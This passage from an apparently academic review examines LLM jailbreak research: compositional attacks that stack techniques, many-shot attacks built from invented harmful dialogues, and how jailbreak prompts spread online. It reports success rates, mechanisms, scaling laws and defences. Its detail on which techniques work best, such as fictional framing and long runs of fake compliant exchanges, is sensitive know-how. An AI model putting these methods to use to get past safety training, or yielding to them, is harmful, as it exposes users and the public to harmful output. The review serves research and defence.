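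The human techniques improved the results. With them, the 20 best attacks on GPT-4o averaged more than 80% success within ten rounds. When the researchers removed them and left only two general-purpose operations, the average was still below 70% after 80 rounds.

Across 10,460 attacks on six models, Doumbouya and colleagues found that success generally rose with the number of techniques in an attack. They take this as support for Wei and colleagues' view that combining techniques helps. An experiment that added one technique at a time would give stronger support. The search generated new attacks by imitating its most successful ones, so attacks with more techniques may also have had better techniques or better wording. Each success rate was also estimated from only five requests, so an attack with a true rate of 20% would appear to have a rate of 40% or more about a quarter of the time.

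The researchers tested the ten best attacks for each model more carefully, on 50 requests. They compared these with 22 published attacks, which had also served as the starting examples:

| Model | Best published attack (ASR, %) | Best attack found (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 94 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 82 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2 | 44 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58 | 90 |
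| Llama 3 8B | 28 | 74 |

These improvements are large, but they measure the benefit of search more than the benefit of combining techniques, since some of the published attacks, such as AIM, were already combinations. The judge, GPT-4 with a written prompt, agreed with the majority of human labellers on only 78% of a sample of 122 answers, while individual people agreed with that majority 93% of the time. The results for the Claude models are not comparable with the others, because Anthropic noticed the experiment and put extra safety filters on the researchers' account.

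Each model's best attacks had limited and uneven success on the other five models. Attacks made for one OpenAI or Anthropic model had some success on the other model from the same company. Those made for the larger Llama did not transfer to the smaller one. All six sets worked well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which is better evidence that these two models were easy targets than that the attacks were unusually general. The search had adapted each attack to a single model, so some loss of success on other models was to be expected. A combination that a person wrote without testing it on any model might transfer more evenly, though it would probably start from a lower success rate.

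### Techniques from real users

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) took the techniques in *WildTeaming at Scale* from ordinary chatbot users who had not been instructed to attack the models. They started with two large public collections of conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that a moderation filter had flagged and that got harmful answers from a model with little safety training. They then used GPT-4 to identify the techniques in each prompt, and grouped the 105,438 uses it found into 5,688 distinct techniques.

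The average prompt contained 6.3 techniques. Collections of "Do Anything Now"-style prompts had about as many, but three public datasets for safety training averaged only about two. This supports the argument that real attacks fall outside what models learn to refuse, at least for models trained on public data. The figures are approximate because GPT-4 may have split what a person would consider one technique into two, and the selection favoured prompts that had worked on at least one weak model.

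The WildTeaming system picks a few of these techniques at random and has a language model rewrite a harmful request with them. It does not learn from earlier successes, as *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out, but it did about as well as PAIR, which revises its prompts after seeing the target's answers. With several attempts allowed, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4 and PAIR on 78.6%, a difference of two requests. WildTeaming's lead was larger when the test required several different attacks on the same request. Given 30 attempts to find one, two, three, four or five distinct attacks, WildTeaming's success rate averaged 60% and PAIR's 45%. Combining techniques therefore seems to have increased the variety of successful attacks more than the share of requests that succeeded.

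Adding techniques probably helped only up to a point. The longer version of *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) got its best results by combining four, one of which was always the same, but it tested this on only 41 requests and one weak model, Vicuna-7B. Choosing all four at random lowered success from 95.1% to 92.7%, a difference of one request.

Jiang and colleagues also provide direct evidence about prompt transfer. They made a fixed set of 2,000 harmful prompts, by the same method they had used to combine two to seven techniques at random, and ran it on 25 chat models. Success ranged from 15% on Llama 3 8B to 76% on Mistral-7B:

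| Models | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Tulu 2 (six models) | 60–69 |
| OLMo 7B (two) | 57–67 |
| Vicuna (two) | 63–65 |
| Mistral-7B and Mixtral | 69–76 |
| Gemma (four) | 16–29 |
| Llama 3 (two) | 15–25 |
| GPT-3.5 (three versions) | 44–61 |
| GPT-4 (four versions) | 29–39 |

No model resisted the whole set, and the prompts kept working as OpenAI updated its models. They succeeded 36%, 39%, 29% and 37% of the time on the four versions of GPT-4 released between June 2023 and April 2024, and the newest of the three GPT-3.5 versions was the most vulnerable. But these rates are averages over 2,000 prompts, and two models with the same average may have failed on different prompts. The researchers also didn't report how often the plain requests, or requests with only one technique, would have succeeded. The test is therefore good evidence that compositional prompts transfer between models, but it doesn't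 show whether they work because they combine techniques.

The same project gives reason to think that safety training can work despite the number of possible combinations. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general instructions, then repeated the training with different kinds of safety data added, and tested each version on the 2,000 prompts. Without safety data, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time. Adding plain harmful and harmless requests lowered the success rate to 57.5%. When the data also included randomly combined prompts, both harmful and harmless, the rate fell to 1.7%, and the model refused only 1.6% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

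The model can't have seen every combination in training, so it must have learned something that applied to new ones. Shida and colleagues argue that developers could not practically cover all the combinations with training data, but this result suggests that they may not need to. However, the test was favourable because the same system produced both the training and test prompts. On a separate set of prompts in the style of "Do Anything Now", the jailbreak success rate fell from 66% to 14%, a large improvement but one that leaves more of the problem unsolved.

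### Twelve techniques in 132 pairs

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) states flatly that attackers succeed by recombining components. It cites three kinds of evidence. In an earlier study, stacked separators, which mark where one instruction ends and another begins, worked better than single ones. Giarrusso and colleagues found that techniques often occur together and identified the most successful pair. Attacks have also come to include more stages over three years. Only the separator study compares a combination with its parts. Any collection of attacks will have a most successful pair, even if most pairs work less well than single techniques, and attackers may use more stages even if some of them don't help.

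Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, made the comparison systematically. They used 12 simple techniques, each of which a language model applied by rewriting the request. They began by testing each technique alone on the 520 AdvBench requests and three models. An answer counted as a success if a language-model judge found it unsafe and a second check found that it fulfilled the original request. The table gives the success rates:

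| Technique | DeepSeek (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional frame | 63.1 | 69.9 | 46.6 |
| Fallacious argument | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| False claims about what is acceptable | 16.3 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Translation | 6.2 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| A few planted examples | 7.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 |
| Text for the model to complete | 6.7 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
| Cipher | 4.0 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| Claimed privileges | 12.9 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
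| Role play | 8.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Paraphrase | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Characters replaced or scrambled | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **11.9** | **14.8** | **7.0** |

The fictional frame was far more effective than anything else. Without it, the averages would be 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%. Role play did much worse than in Shah and colleagues' study, which used tailored characters and many harmless questions.

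The researchers then applied the techniques in pairs. For techniques M₁ and M₂ and a request p, the final prompt was

p″ = M₂(M₁(p))

Order matters because the second technique rewrites the first one's output. Twelve techniques give 132 ordered pairs (12 × 11), and applying each pair to 520 requests produces 68,640 combined prompts for each model.

Each pair had to pass two tests. The first, completeness, asks whether both techniques are still recognisable in the final prompt. If paraphrasing has removed the scrambled characters, for instance, the prompt contains only one technique. Bugnot and colleagues used language models to check this, and these were right about 92% of the time on 266 prompts that the researchers had labelled themselves. The second test, validity, requires the pair to have a higher success rate than either technique alone:

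ASR(M₁ then M₂) > max(ASR(M₁), ASR(M₂))

If one technique succeeds 5% of the time and another 60%, a pair that succeeds 40% of the time does much better than the weaker technique but fails the test, because the attacker would do better with the stronger one alone. The researchers calculated each pair's rate only from prompts in which both techniques had survived, and excluded pairs that had fewer such prompts than the median pair. For DeepSeek, the median was just 134 of 520 prompts.

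Many pairs failed the first test. When character scrambling came first, most pairs left no prompts in which both techniques survived, and ciphers caused similar trouble. Techniques that work through meaning survived much better, and false claims about what is acceptable lasted in about 420 of 520 prompts on average. However, when the researchers combined the order to ignore earlier instructions with each of four techniques that change the form or wording of the request, both survived in an average of 338 prompts, but only 0.76% of those succeeded.

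Adding the fictional frame after a weaker technique was consistently less successful than using the frame alone, so the weaker technique had reduced the frame's effect. The combination at first seemed to work well because its success rate was often well above that of the weaker technique alone. Putting the frame first was also generally less successful than using it alone.

Only 5% to 14% of the pairs passed both tests, depending on the model, and no pair did so on all three. One table in the paper lists a pair that includes the fictional frame as a gain on every model, but this is probably a gain over the weaker technique in the pair, since the frame did better alone according to the text. In the same table, two of the 11 pairs that began with false claims raised success on DeepSeek, seven on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4. Some pairs that ended with a few planted examples passed both tests on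 DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4.

### How much weight the pair experiment can bear

The paper's formula for the 5% to 14% figure divides by all 132 pairs, including the half that the researchers excluded for having too few complete prompts. Among the pairs they compared, the share was roughly 10% to 28%. The validity test also sets no minimum gain. A pair exactly as good as the better of its two techniques would come out ahead by chance about half the time, so some of the successful pairs may be flukes. In addition, the pair's rate came from a subset of the requests, while each single technique's rate came from all 520. The pair would therefore look better than it was if the subset was easier than the full set, and worse if it was harder.

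No pair succeeded on all three models, which is stronger evidence. On the model with the fewest successful pairs, about seven of 132 (5%) succeeded. If the gains from combining techniques transferred fully, those seven would also have succeeded on the other two models. If the gains on different models were unrelated, we would expect about 0.1 pairs to succeed on all three by chance. The observed zero is consistent with unrelated gains, but with such small numbers it is also compatible with weak transfer.

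Bugnot and colleagues probably made success less likely by applying each technique blindly to the output of the one before it, without checking that the result still made sense. A person would be unlikely to scramble a request and then try to turn it into a story. Bugnot and colleagues accept that their method is naive and describe it as a lower bound on the threat. Wei and colleagues' techniques were less likely to overwrite each other because they mostly affected different parts of the prompt, with an encoding for the request and separate instructions for the answer. In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiment, a persona and a scenario written to fit together achieved far more than either did alone. Timm and colleagues tested how much an attacker's judgement helps on newer models by comparing expert combinations with random ones.

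The experiment tests only two techniques at a time, and its models were old by May 2026. The researchers chose these models because stricter ones would have blocked all the weak techniques, leaving little to compare. A few combinations could still work on a model that nearly always refuses, but this experiment would be a poor guide to which ones.

### What carries over to another model

Bugnot and colleagues' results suggest that a strong technique can transfer even when the benefit of combining it with another does not. The concentration index, the earlier measure of how evenly success is spread over models, shows that the fictional frame transferred. For three models, the index has a minimum of 0.33, which means success is spread evenly. The fictional frame scores 0.34, equivalent to working equally well on 2.9 of the three models. The cipher scores 0.67, equivalent to 1.5 models, because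 most of its success was on GPT-3.5.

A compositional prompt that contains a fictional frame may therefore work on many models mainly because the frame does. An observer who saw only the finished prompt could easily credit the combination. To find out, we would have to compare the prompt with its best part on each model:

gain = ASR(whole prompt) − ASR(best part alone)

By this calculation, Wei and colleagues' combination of three techniques gained 22 percentage points on GPT-4 and 28 on Claude but lost 28 on GPT-3.5, which couldn't read the encoding. It would also have failed Bugnot and colleagues' standard of beating both parts on every model, even though its substantial advantage carried over between the two more capable models.

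The two experiments also differ in what they transferred. Wei and colleagues used nearly the same text on every model, changing little more than the company and model names in some role-play prompts. Bugnot and colleagues report different completeness counts for each target, although completeness depends only on the prompt. This suggests that they generated new prompts for each model. If so, their experiment tests method transfer, and the random rewriting may have caused some of the differences between models.

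The evidence does not support a general claim that compositional prompts transfer better than simpler ones. Transfer depends largely on whether any one technique in a prompt is enough or all of them are needed. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to have people write coherent prompts, remove one technique at a time, and run every version unchanged on several current models.

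## Many-shot demonstrations

In a many-shot attack, the attacker shows the model one invented exchange after another in which an assistant answers a harmful question, until the model does the same. The attack doesn't need a character, a disguise or a clever combination of techniques. The attacker doesn't have to adapt the text to a particular model, so the attack is a fairly clean test of whether different models share a weakness. Researchers can also vary its strength precisely by adding or removing examples.

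### How examples change the next answer

The attack relies on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues describe a simplified model of how this could happen. In the early layers, the network gathers what matters about each example onto that example's last token. In a middle layer, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones) collects these summaries and passes their average to the final question. The later layers use the average to produce an answer. If vᵢ is the summary of example i, the head passes on

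h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Any single example is a poor guide to what the examples have in common, because its topic or wording is unusual. As n grows, these peculiarities cancel out and h approaches a stable value. The probability of a harmful answer also approaches a limit, and its average distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Anil and colleagues left it to later work to test whether real models work this way.

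In every example in the attack prompt, the assistant answers. Safety training makes the model more likely to refuse, so a few examples usually have little effect. The attack therefore became practical only when context windows were long enough to hold many examples. The longest prompts in the main experiment were nearly 70,000 tokens. If those prompts contained 205 examples, the maximum, each example averaged about 340 tokens, and the 4,000-token windows of early 2023 would have held about a dozen.

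### Experiments on the models of 2023

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of behaviour: answering harmful requests, giving malevolent answers to yes-or-no personality questions, and insulting users who had asked something harmless. They ran most of the experiments on Claude 2.0, and the table gives the percentage of harmful requests it answered. Claude 2.0 was also the judge, with instructions for detecting refusals. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled answers.

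| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

A dozen examples would have had almost no effect on requests for violent or hateful content. Even with 205 examples, the attack failed on most of these requests, though its success rate was still rising. Insults were much easier to obtain, and about eight examples were enough to get them more than half the time.

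The personality questions were the only ones the researchers tested on all five of their models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B). With about 128 examples, every model gave psychopathic answers nearly 100% of the time. This is striking agreement between models from four companies, but answering "yes" to a personality question requires no dangerous knowledge, and developers may not have trained their models very hard to avoid it. The success rates for harmful requests come from Claude 2.0 alone.

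A separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code and 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of them. PAIR, the best of the other methods that need no access to the weights, had succeeded on 2% in HarmBench's own tests. The team used GPT-4 to judge the answers, while HarmBench used its own classifier. When the two judges disagreed, GPT-4 had usually labelled the answer harmless, so the difference in judges probably didn't create the gap.

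An attacker who wants dangerous information can't write examples that already contain it, so it matters whether examples on other subjects work. For requests about deception, examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. In most other categories, leaving out examples on the request's own subject weakened the attack, though it still improved with more examples. Anil and colleagues infer that a long and varied enough prompt could become a universal jailbreak.

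The researchers also swapped the labels that mark who is speaking, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The attack still worked, and these changes even seemed to strengthen it. In ordinary conversations labelled with arbitrary words such as "banana" and "orange", the model learned from context which word stood for which speaker. Within a few exchanges, its internal representations of those words came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels.

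### The power law

A success rate of zero reveals little about how close an attack is to working. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a given harmful answer, which can rise a great deal before the model ever produces one. On all three kinds of behaviour, the results followed a power law:

−log p ≈ C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, p is the probability of the harmful answer, and the logarithm is natural. −log p is 0 when the answer is certain and increases as it becomes less likely. With one example, −log p equals C + K. The exponent α determines how quickly −log p falls as examples are added, and K is the part that remains however many the attacker adds.

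The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Let C be 8, α be 0.5 and K be 0. With 256 examples, n^(−α) is 1/16, so −log p is 8/16, or 0.5, and p is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. If training doubles C to 16, the same 256 examples give a probability of only 0.37, and the attacker needs 1,024 to get back to 0.61. The last column shows what would happen if training instead halved the exponent:

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
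|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

With the smaller exponent α, p would take 65,536 examples to reach 0.61. If α were zero, adding examples would not raise p at all, and if K were 3, p would stay below 0.05 however many examples were added. A developer would therefore much rather change α or K than C.

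For yes-or-no questions, p is close to the chance of success. For harmful requests, it is the probability of one exact answer that may be several paragraphs long, and −log p was typically in the hundreds. The model could have worded a harmful answer in many other ways, so the power law doesn't directly predict the percentages in the earlier table.

Harmless tasks, including trivia and common-sense questions, also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, it may be difficult to remove the attack without damaging in-context learning.

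Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family generally had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples. That would make sense if the attack depends on in-context learning, which larger models tend to do better. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, however, the results on two harmless benchmarks fitted a formula with the same exponent at every size.

### Why safety training delayed the attack

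Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while training Claude models. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C but did not reduce α. They then trained the models on attack prompts with up to ten invented exchanges, demonstrating or rewarding harmless replies. In tests with up to 30 exchanges, C had risen further and α was about the same. In their summary for Anthropic, they concluded that such training had "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

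In the illustration, this is the increase from 256 examples to 1,024. At 340 tokens each, 1,024 examples would use about 350,000 tokens, so a delay of this size could protect a model with a shorter context window. The protection would weaken if the developer lengthened the window, or if the attacker lowered C by adding another technique, which Anil and colleagues showed was possible.

Part of the increase in C may have little to do with safety. Training changes a model's style, which makes any particular wording less likely even if the model is just as likely to comply. During reinforcement learning, the harmless answers used in the tests also became less likely, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch between those answers and what the trained model tends to write.

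Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer a different explanation of why training only delays the attack. They treat the model as if it were estimating which of several patterns it is looking at. In the simplest version there are two patterns, one in which the assistant refuses and one in which it complies, and every example is evidence for the second:

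odds of compliance = prior odds × rⁿ

The prior odds are those before any examples, and r is how many times more likely each example is if the assistant is one that complies. If, for example, the prior odds are one in a million and r is 1.1, it takes about 145 examples to reach even odds. If safety training makes unprompted compliance a thousand times less likely, lowering the prior odds to one in a billion, the attacker needs about 217 examples, only 72 more.

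This delay is less comforting than the one the power law implies, because lowering the prior odds under the Bayesian law only adds to the number of examples needed, while raising C under the power law multiplies it.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either formula. Arora and colleagues compared them on small models trained on artificial data. When they fitted each formula to the whole curve, the errors were almost the same. When they fitted only the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had a typical error of 4.9% of the average probability, against 6.2% for the power law. They also applied their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but examples brought it back just as readily, which agrees with the finding about α. In the small artificial models, however, enough fine-tuning did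 suppress the unwanted pattern itself, and larger models needed more of it. Whether training changes the exponent may therefore depend on the amount or kind of training.

### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

A more recent theory compares the attack to fine-tuning a model on harmful data. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples. With one example, the models' activations lay among those for harmful requests. They moved closer to those for harmless requests with each increase, and with 16 examples they were clearly on the harmless side. Chen and colleagues argue that each example changes the model's processing roughly as one step of fine-tuning would, except that the change disappears after the reply.

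The drift is evidence of a cumulative effect, but the theory behind it is less rigorous than the paper's claims of proof suggest. It relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes. Its main formula also divides the total effect of the examples by their number, which gives an average that need not grow as the attacker adds more. The position of the activations also didn't determine what the models did. Qwen's activations were on the harmless side after 16 examples, yet the attack succeeded less than half the time even with many more. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery had similarly found that a jailbreak's success rate did not match how much it reduced the apparent harmfulness of a request.

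### Adding text to the prompt

A developer can also change the model's input without changing the model. Anil and colleagues tried two ways on Claude 2.0. In a test on deception with 205 examples, putting 20 examples of refusals before the attacker's text lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Putting warnings before and after the text that the question might be a trick and that the model could refuse lowered it to 2%. The warnings worked about as well against shorter attacks, but the researchers did not measure whether the warnings made the model less helpful with ordinary requests.

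The two defences differ in content, but also in position, since only the warnings put anything after the attack. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that position matters a great deal. Their defence consists of a single harmful question with a refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the success rate from 63.5% to 58.0% at the start of the prompt, to 42.5% in the middle of the examples, and to 4.2% at the end. Here are the results for HarmBench requests with the refusal at the end, along with those for Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation:

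| Model | Many-shot, no defence (%) | Many-shot, refusal added (%) | Crescendo, no defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 57.0 |

(The paper presents the undefended figures for Llama and Qwen as results for 32 examples in one place, and for 64 and 256 in another, so it is uncertain how many examples produced them.)

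Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point with the defence in place, so the model probably doesn't lose track of the attacker's question when the added refusal follows it. The defence also caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. It is less clear how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it. The attacks in the test came from earlier papers, and such an attacker could try to write examples in which the assistant ignores this kind of interruption.

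### Combining fine-tuning with cleaned-up input

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, challenged the conclusion that fine-tuning cannot change the exponent. (Panickssery was also one of Anil's co-authors.) They combined two defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The first stripped the user's text of the reserved tokens that mark speakers, so an attacker had to invent labels. The second fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. Half of those attacks used invented labels. The rest of the training data was normal conversations and some number puzzles, to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

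The table gives the percentage of inappropriate answers to the longest attacks, averaged over two judge models. These attacks had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of questions:

| Test | No defence | Tokens removed | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
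| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Removing the tokens was surprisingly effective against harmful questions, given that changing the labels had not protected Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model couldn't make sense of the invented labels, in which case the benefit might disappear in a more capable model. Fine-tuning made the power law much flatter, and on most of the tests additional examples stopped helping the attacker. The model still learned a harmless pattern from examples as well as before, so developers may be able to suppress this use of in-context learning without losing the rest.

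Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the invented labels in the training data, but how closely the training attacks matched the test attacks in length may be just as important. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested with up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks about as long as those in their tests. They may have flattened the curve only over the range that the training covered. On the first set of questions, some slope remained, and they estimate that jailbreaks would begin again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, a quarter of that length. But other researchers have run Llama 3.1 on prompts of 128,000 tokens, so by Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate the attack could return well within the model's range.

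They also tried changing the model's activations, but the changes were either too weak to stop the attack or also disrupted ordinary learning from examples. Training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful answers, so that it would learn to tell them from its own, greatly flattened the curve. They abandoned this approach because the model might have learned to behave badly itself.

### Whether length or content does the work

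All these explanations assume that the model imitates what the examples contain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that prompt length matters more. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Success depended mainly on the number of tokens, whether they filled a given length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. So did one exchange repeated hundreds of times, and even meaningless filler text. Varying the topics gave no consistent advantage.

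However, Kim and colleagues began each of these prompts with an instruction, and in the main experiments they used a malicious one that gave the model a secret role. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, although attacks succeeded more often near the maximum length. The main results therefore concern a persona-like instruction followed by a great deal of text. Long filler might make a model worse at recognising that it should refuse such an instruction, even if the model isn't imitating anything. That would be a different weakness from the one Anil and colleagues studied.

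The choice of models matters too. Kim and colleagues mention that Meta reported fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to defend against many-shot attacks. If that training made the model resist long runs of harmful examples, harmless text would look strong by comparison. A further test supports this reading. Harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones on the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, as expected if the attack works by imitation, but less effective on the finished chat model.

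Prompt length alone can't explain the earlier results on Claude 2.0, where examples of discrimination failed to produce deceptive answers but a more varied set succeeded. A longer prompt also doesn't always make a model more compliant. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models working as agents and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably with length, rising considerably in some models. The models also became much less capable by about 100,000 tokens, even when their context windows were supposed to hold over a million. The evidence seems to fit an account in which examples teach a pattern and great length separately makes a model's behaviour less stable.

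### Tests on more recent models

The attack appears much weaker on the commercial models in Chen and colleagues' study than on their predecessors. It succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Crescendo succeeded on roughly half of the same requests. More examples still helped somewhat. With 256 examples, the success rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. On Llama 3.1 8B, success peaked at 64 examples, which a simple power law doesn't predict.

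These models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is close to the best available at the end of 2026. The tests also can't show why the commercial models resisted. Their developers may have trained them against the attack or placed filters in front of them.

Models that reason before answering may also resist many-shot attacks better when they reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on arithmetic problems. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker had filled with examples of wrong answers. In one version, the answer in every example was 42. The attack grew stronger as the prompt got longer, but more reasoning weakened it and often reduced its success almost to zero, even though nobody had trained the models against these attacks.

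Arithmetic has clear right answers, and the instruction to ignore the passage was explicit. With harmful requests, a model must also decide whether an answer would break the rules, and Zaremba and colleagues report mixed results on these. When another model rewrote the requests, it often found wordings that could be answered without clearly breaking the rules, and additional reasoning didn't reliably help. So reasoning probably helps a model resist following a pattern in its prompt, but helps less when a request's harmfulness is debatable.

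### What transfers

Nobody tunes a many-shot prompt to a source model, so there is no source success rate to compare with its success on other models, and the transfer ratio γ has little meaning. When the attack works on several models, it is best described as method transfer, even if researchers reuse most of the examples. The models share the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which developers deliberately cultivate because users want it.

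Models' ability to learn from examples gives a stronger reason to expect transfer than we have for most persona or compositional prompts, and the results on the five models from 2023 fit this explanation well. But if that ability were all that mattered, the most capable models would be the most vulnerable, and Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Across the four models in their table, the undefended attack has a concentration index of 0.38, the same as if it succeeded equally often on about 2.6 of the models and never on the rest. Perhaps nearly all models can learn from examples, but companies defend them differently.

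The evidence also comes from few models. Most of what we know about the shape of the curve comes from Anil and colleagues, whose results for harmful requests cover a single model. Of the five later studies that tested many-shot prompts, four relied partly or wholly on Llama 3.1 8B. That model had probably been trained against the attack, so the results may not generalize to models without such training.

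### Cost, access and visibility

Anyone can download a model without safety training and use it to generate hundreds of harmful exchanges, which would be tedious to write by hand. For the HarmBench test, Anil and colleagues used answers that earlier researchers had published. The target model must also process the whole prompt on every attempt. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, a 70,000-token prompt costs 21 cents, which is cheap for one question but becomes expensive when trying thousands of variations.

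Someone with only a chat window can't insert an invented history but could paste the exchanges into one message with makeshift labels. This might work better on capable models than on small ones. A long conversation can also produce a real history of concessions. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had at first refused, and the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. The models' earlier lapses remained in the context and may have acted as examples, although the study couldn't separate their effect from that of the user's increasingly indirect requests.

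The attack is also easy to spot. If a prompt contains two hundred harmful questions and answers in plain language, an input filter has two hundred chances to flag it, and the regular alternation of speakers is another warning sign. An attacker can change the labels or encode the text, but the model must still be able to recognise the pattern. Kim and colleagues argue that filters would miss prompts padded with harmless text, but the prompts in their main experiments still contained the malicious instruction and the harmful request, which a filter could find.

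## What observation of communities and real attempts shows

The jailbreaks that people share online are far shorter than many-shot prompts. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreaks from ChatGPT's first year and found an average length of 555 tokens, enough for one or two invented exchanges. Anil and colleagues used hundreds of these exchanges in a prompt. Collections like this mainly record what people write, share and keep using.

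### Who shared jailbreaks in 2023

The final version of the study covers 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, taken from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Shen and colleagues counted 1,405 of them (9%) as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had tagged them that way. Three labellers checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks, but they judged what each prompt was for, not whether it worked. The 9% share also depends heavily on where the researchers looked. All 176 prompts from Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum were jailbreaks, compared with 25 of 3,930 from a website called AIPRM.

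Most posters seem to have been amateurs, since 632 of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once. Another 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. So at least some users were deliberately reusing prompts across models, though the study doesn't record how much they had to rewrite them.

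Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreak prompts until August 2023, but from September more than three-quarters came from websites. Before then, a new kind of prompt typically reached the websites 23 days after it appeared on Reddit or Discord. Shen and colleagues noticed that users had begun to package a prompt with a model as a ready-made service, which someone could use without understanding the jailbreak.

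Public collections probably miss some of the better prompts. One group of similar prompts began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. To avoid detection, the posters had asked others not to spread them.

### From a character to a combination

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 clusters, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared the prompts in each of these clusters over 42 days. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

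The "Do Anything Now" prompts are the earliest of the large clusters. The first one in the data appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants had reached other forums and Discord by 9 February. These early versions average 426 tokens and contain little more than a character and repeated statements that no rules apply to it. Prompts in the next cluster to become popular average 934 tokens and add claims of special privileges, orders to disregard earlier instructions and false statements about what the model knows. In the terms used here, the first cluster consists mainly of persona prompts and the second of compositional ones.

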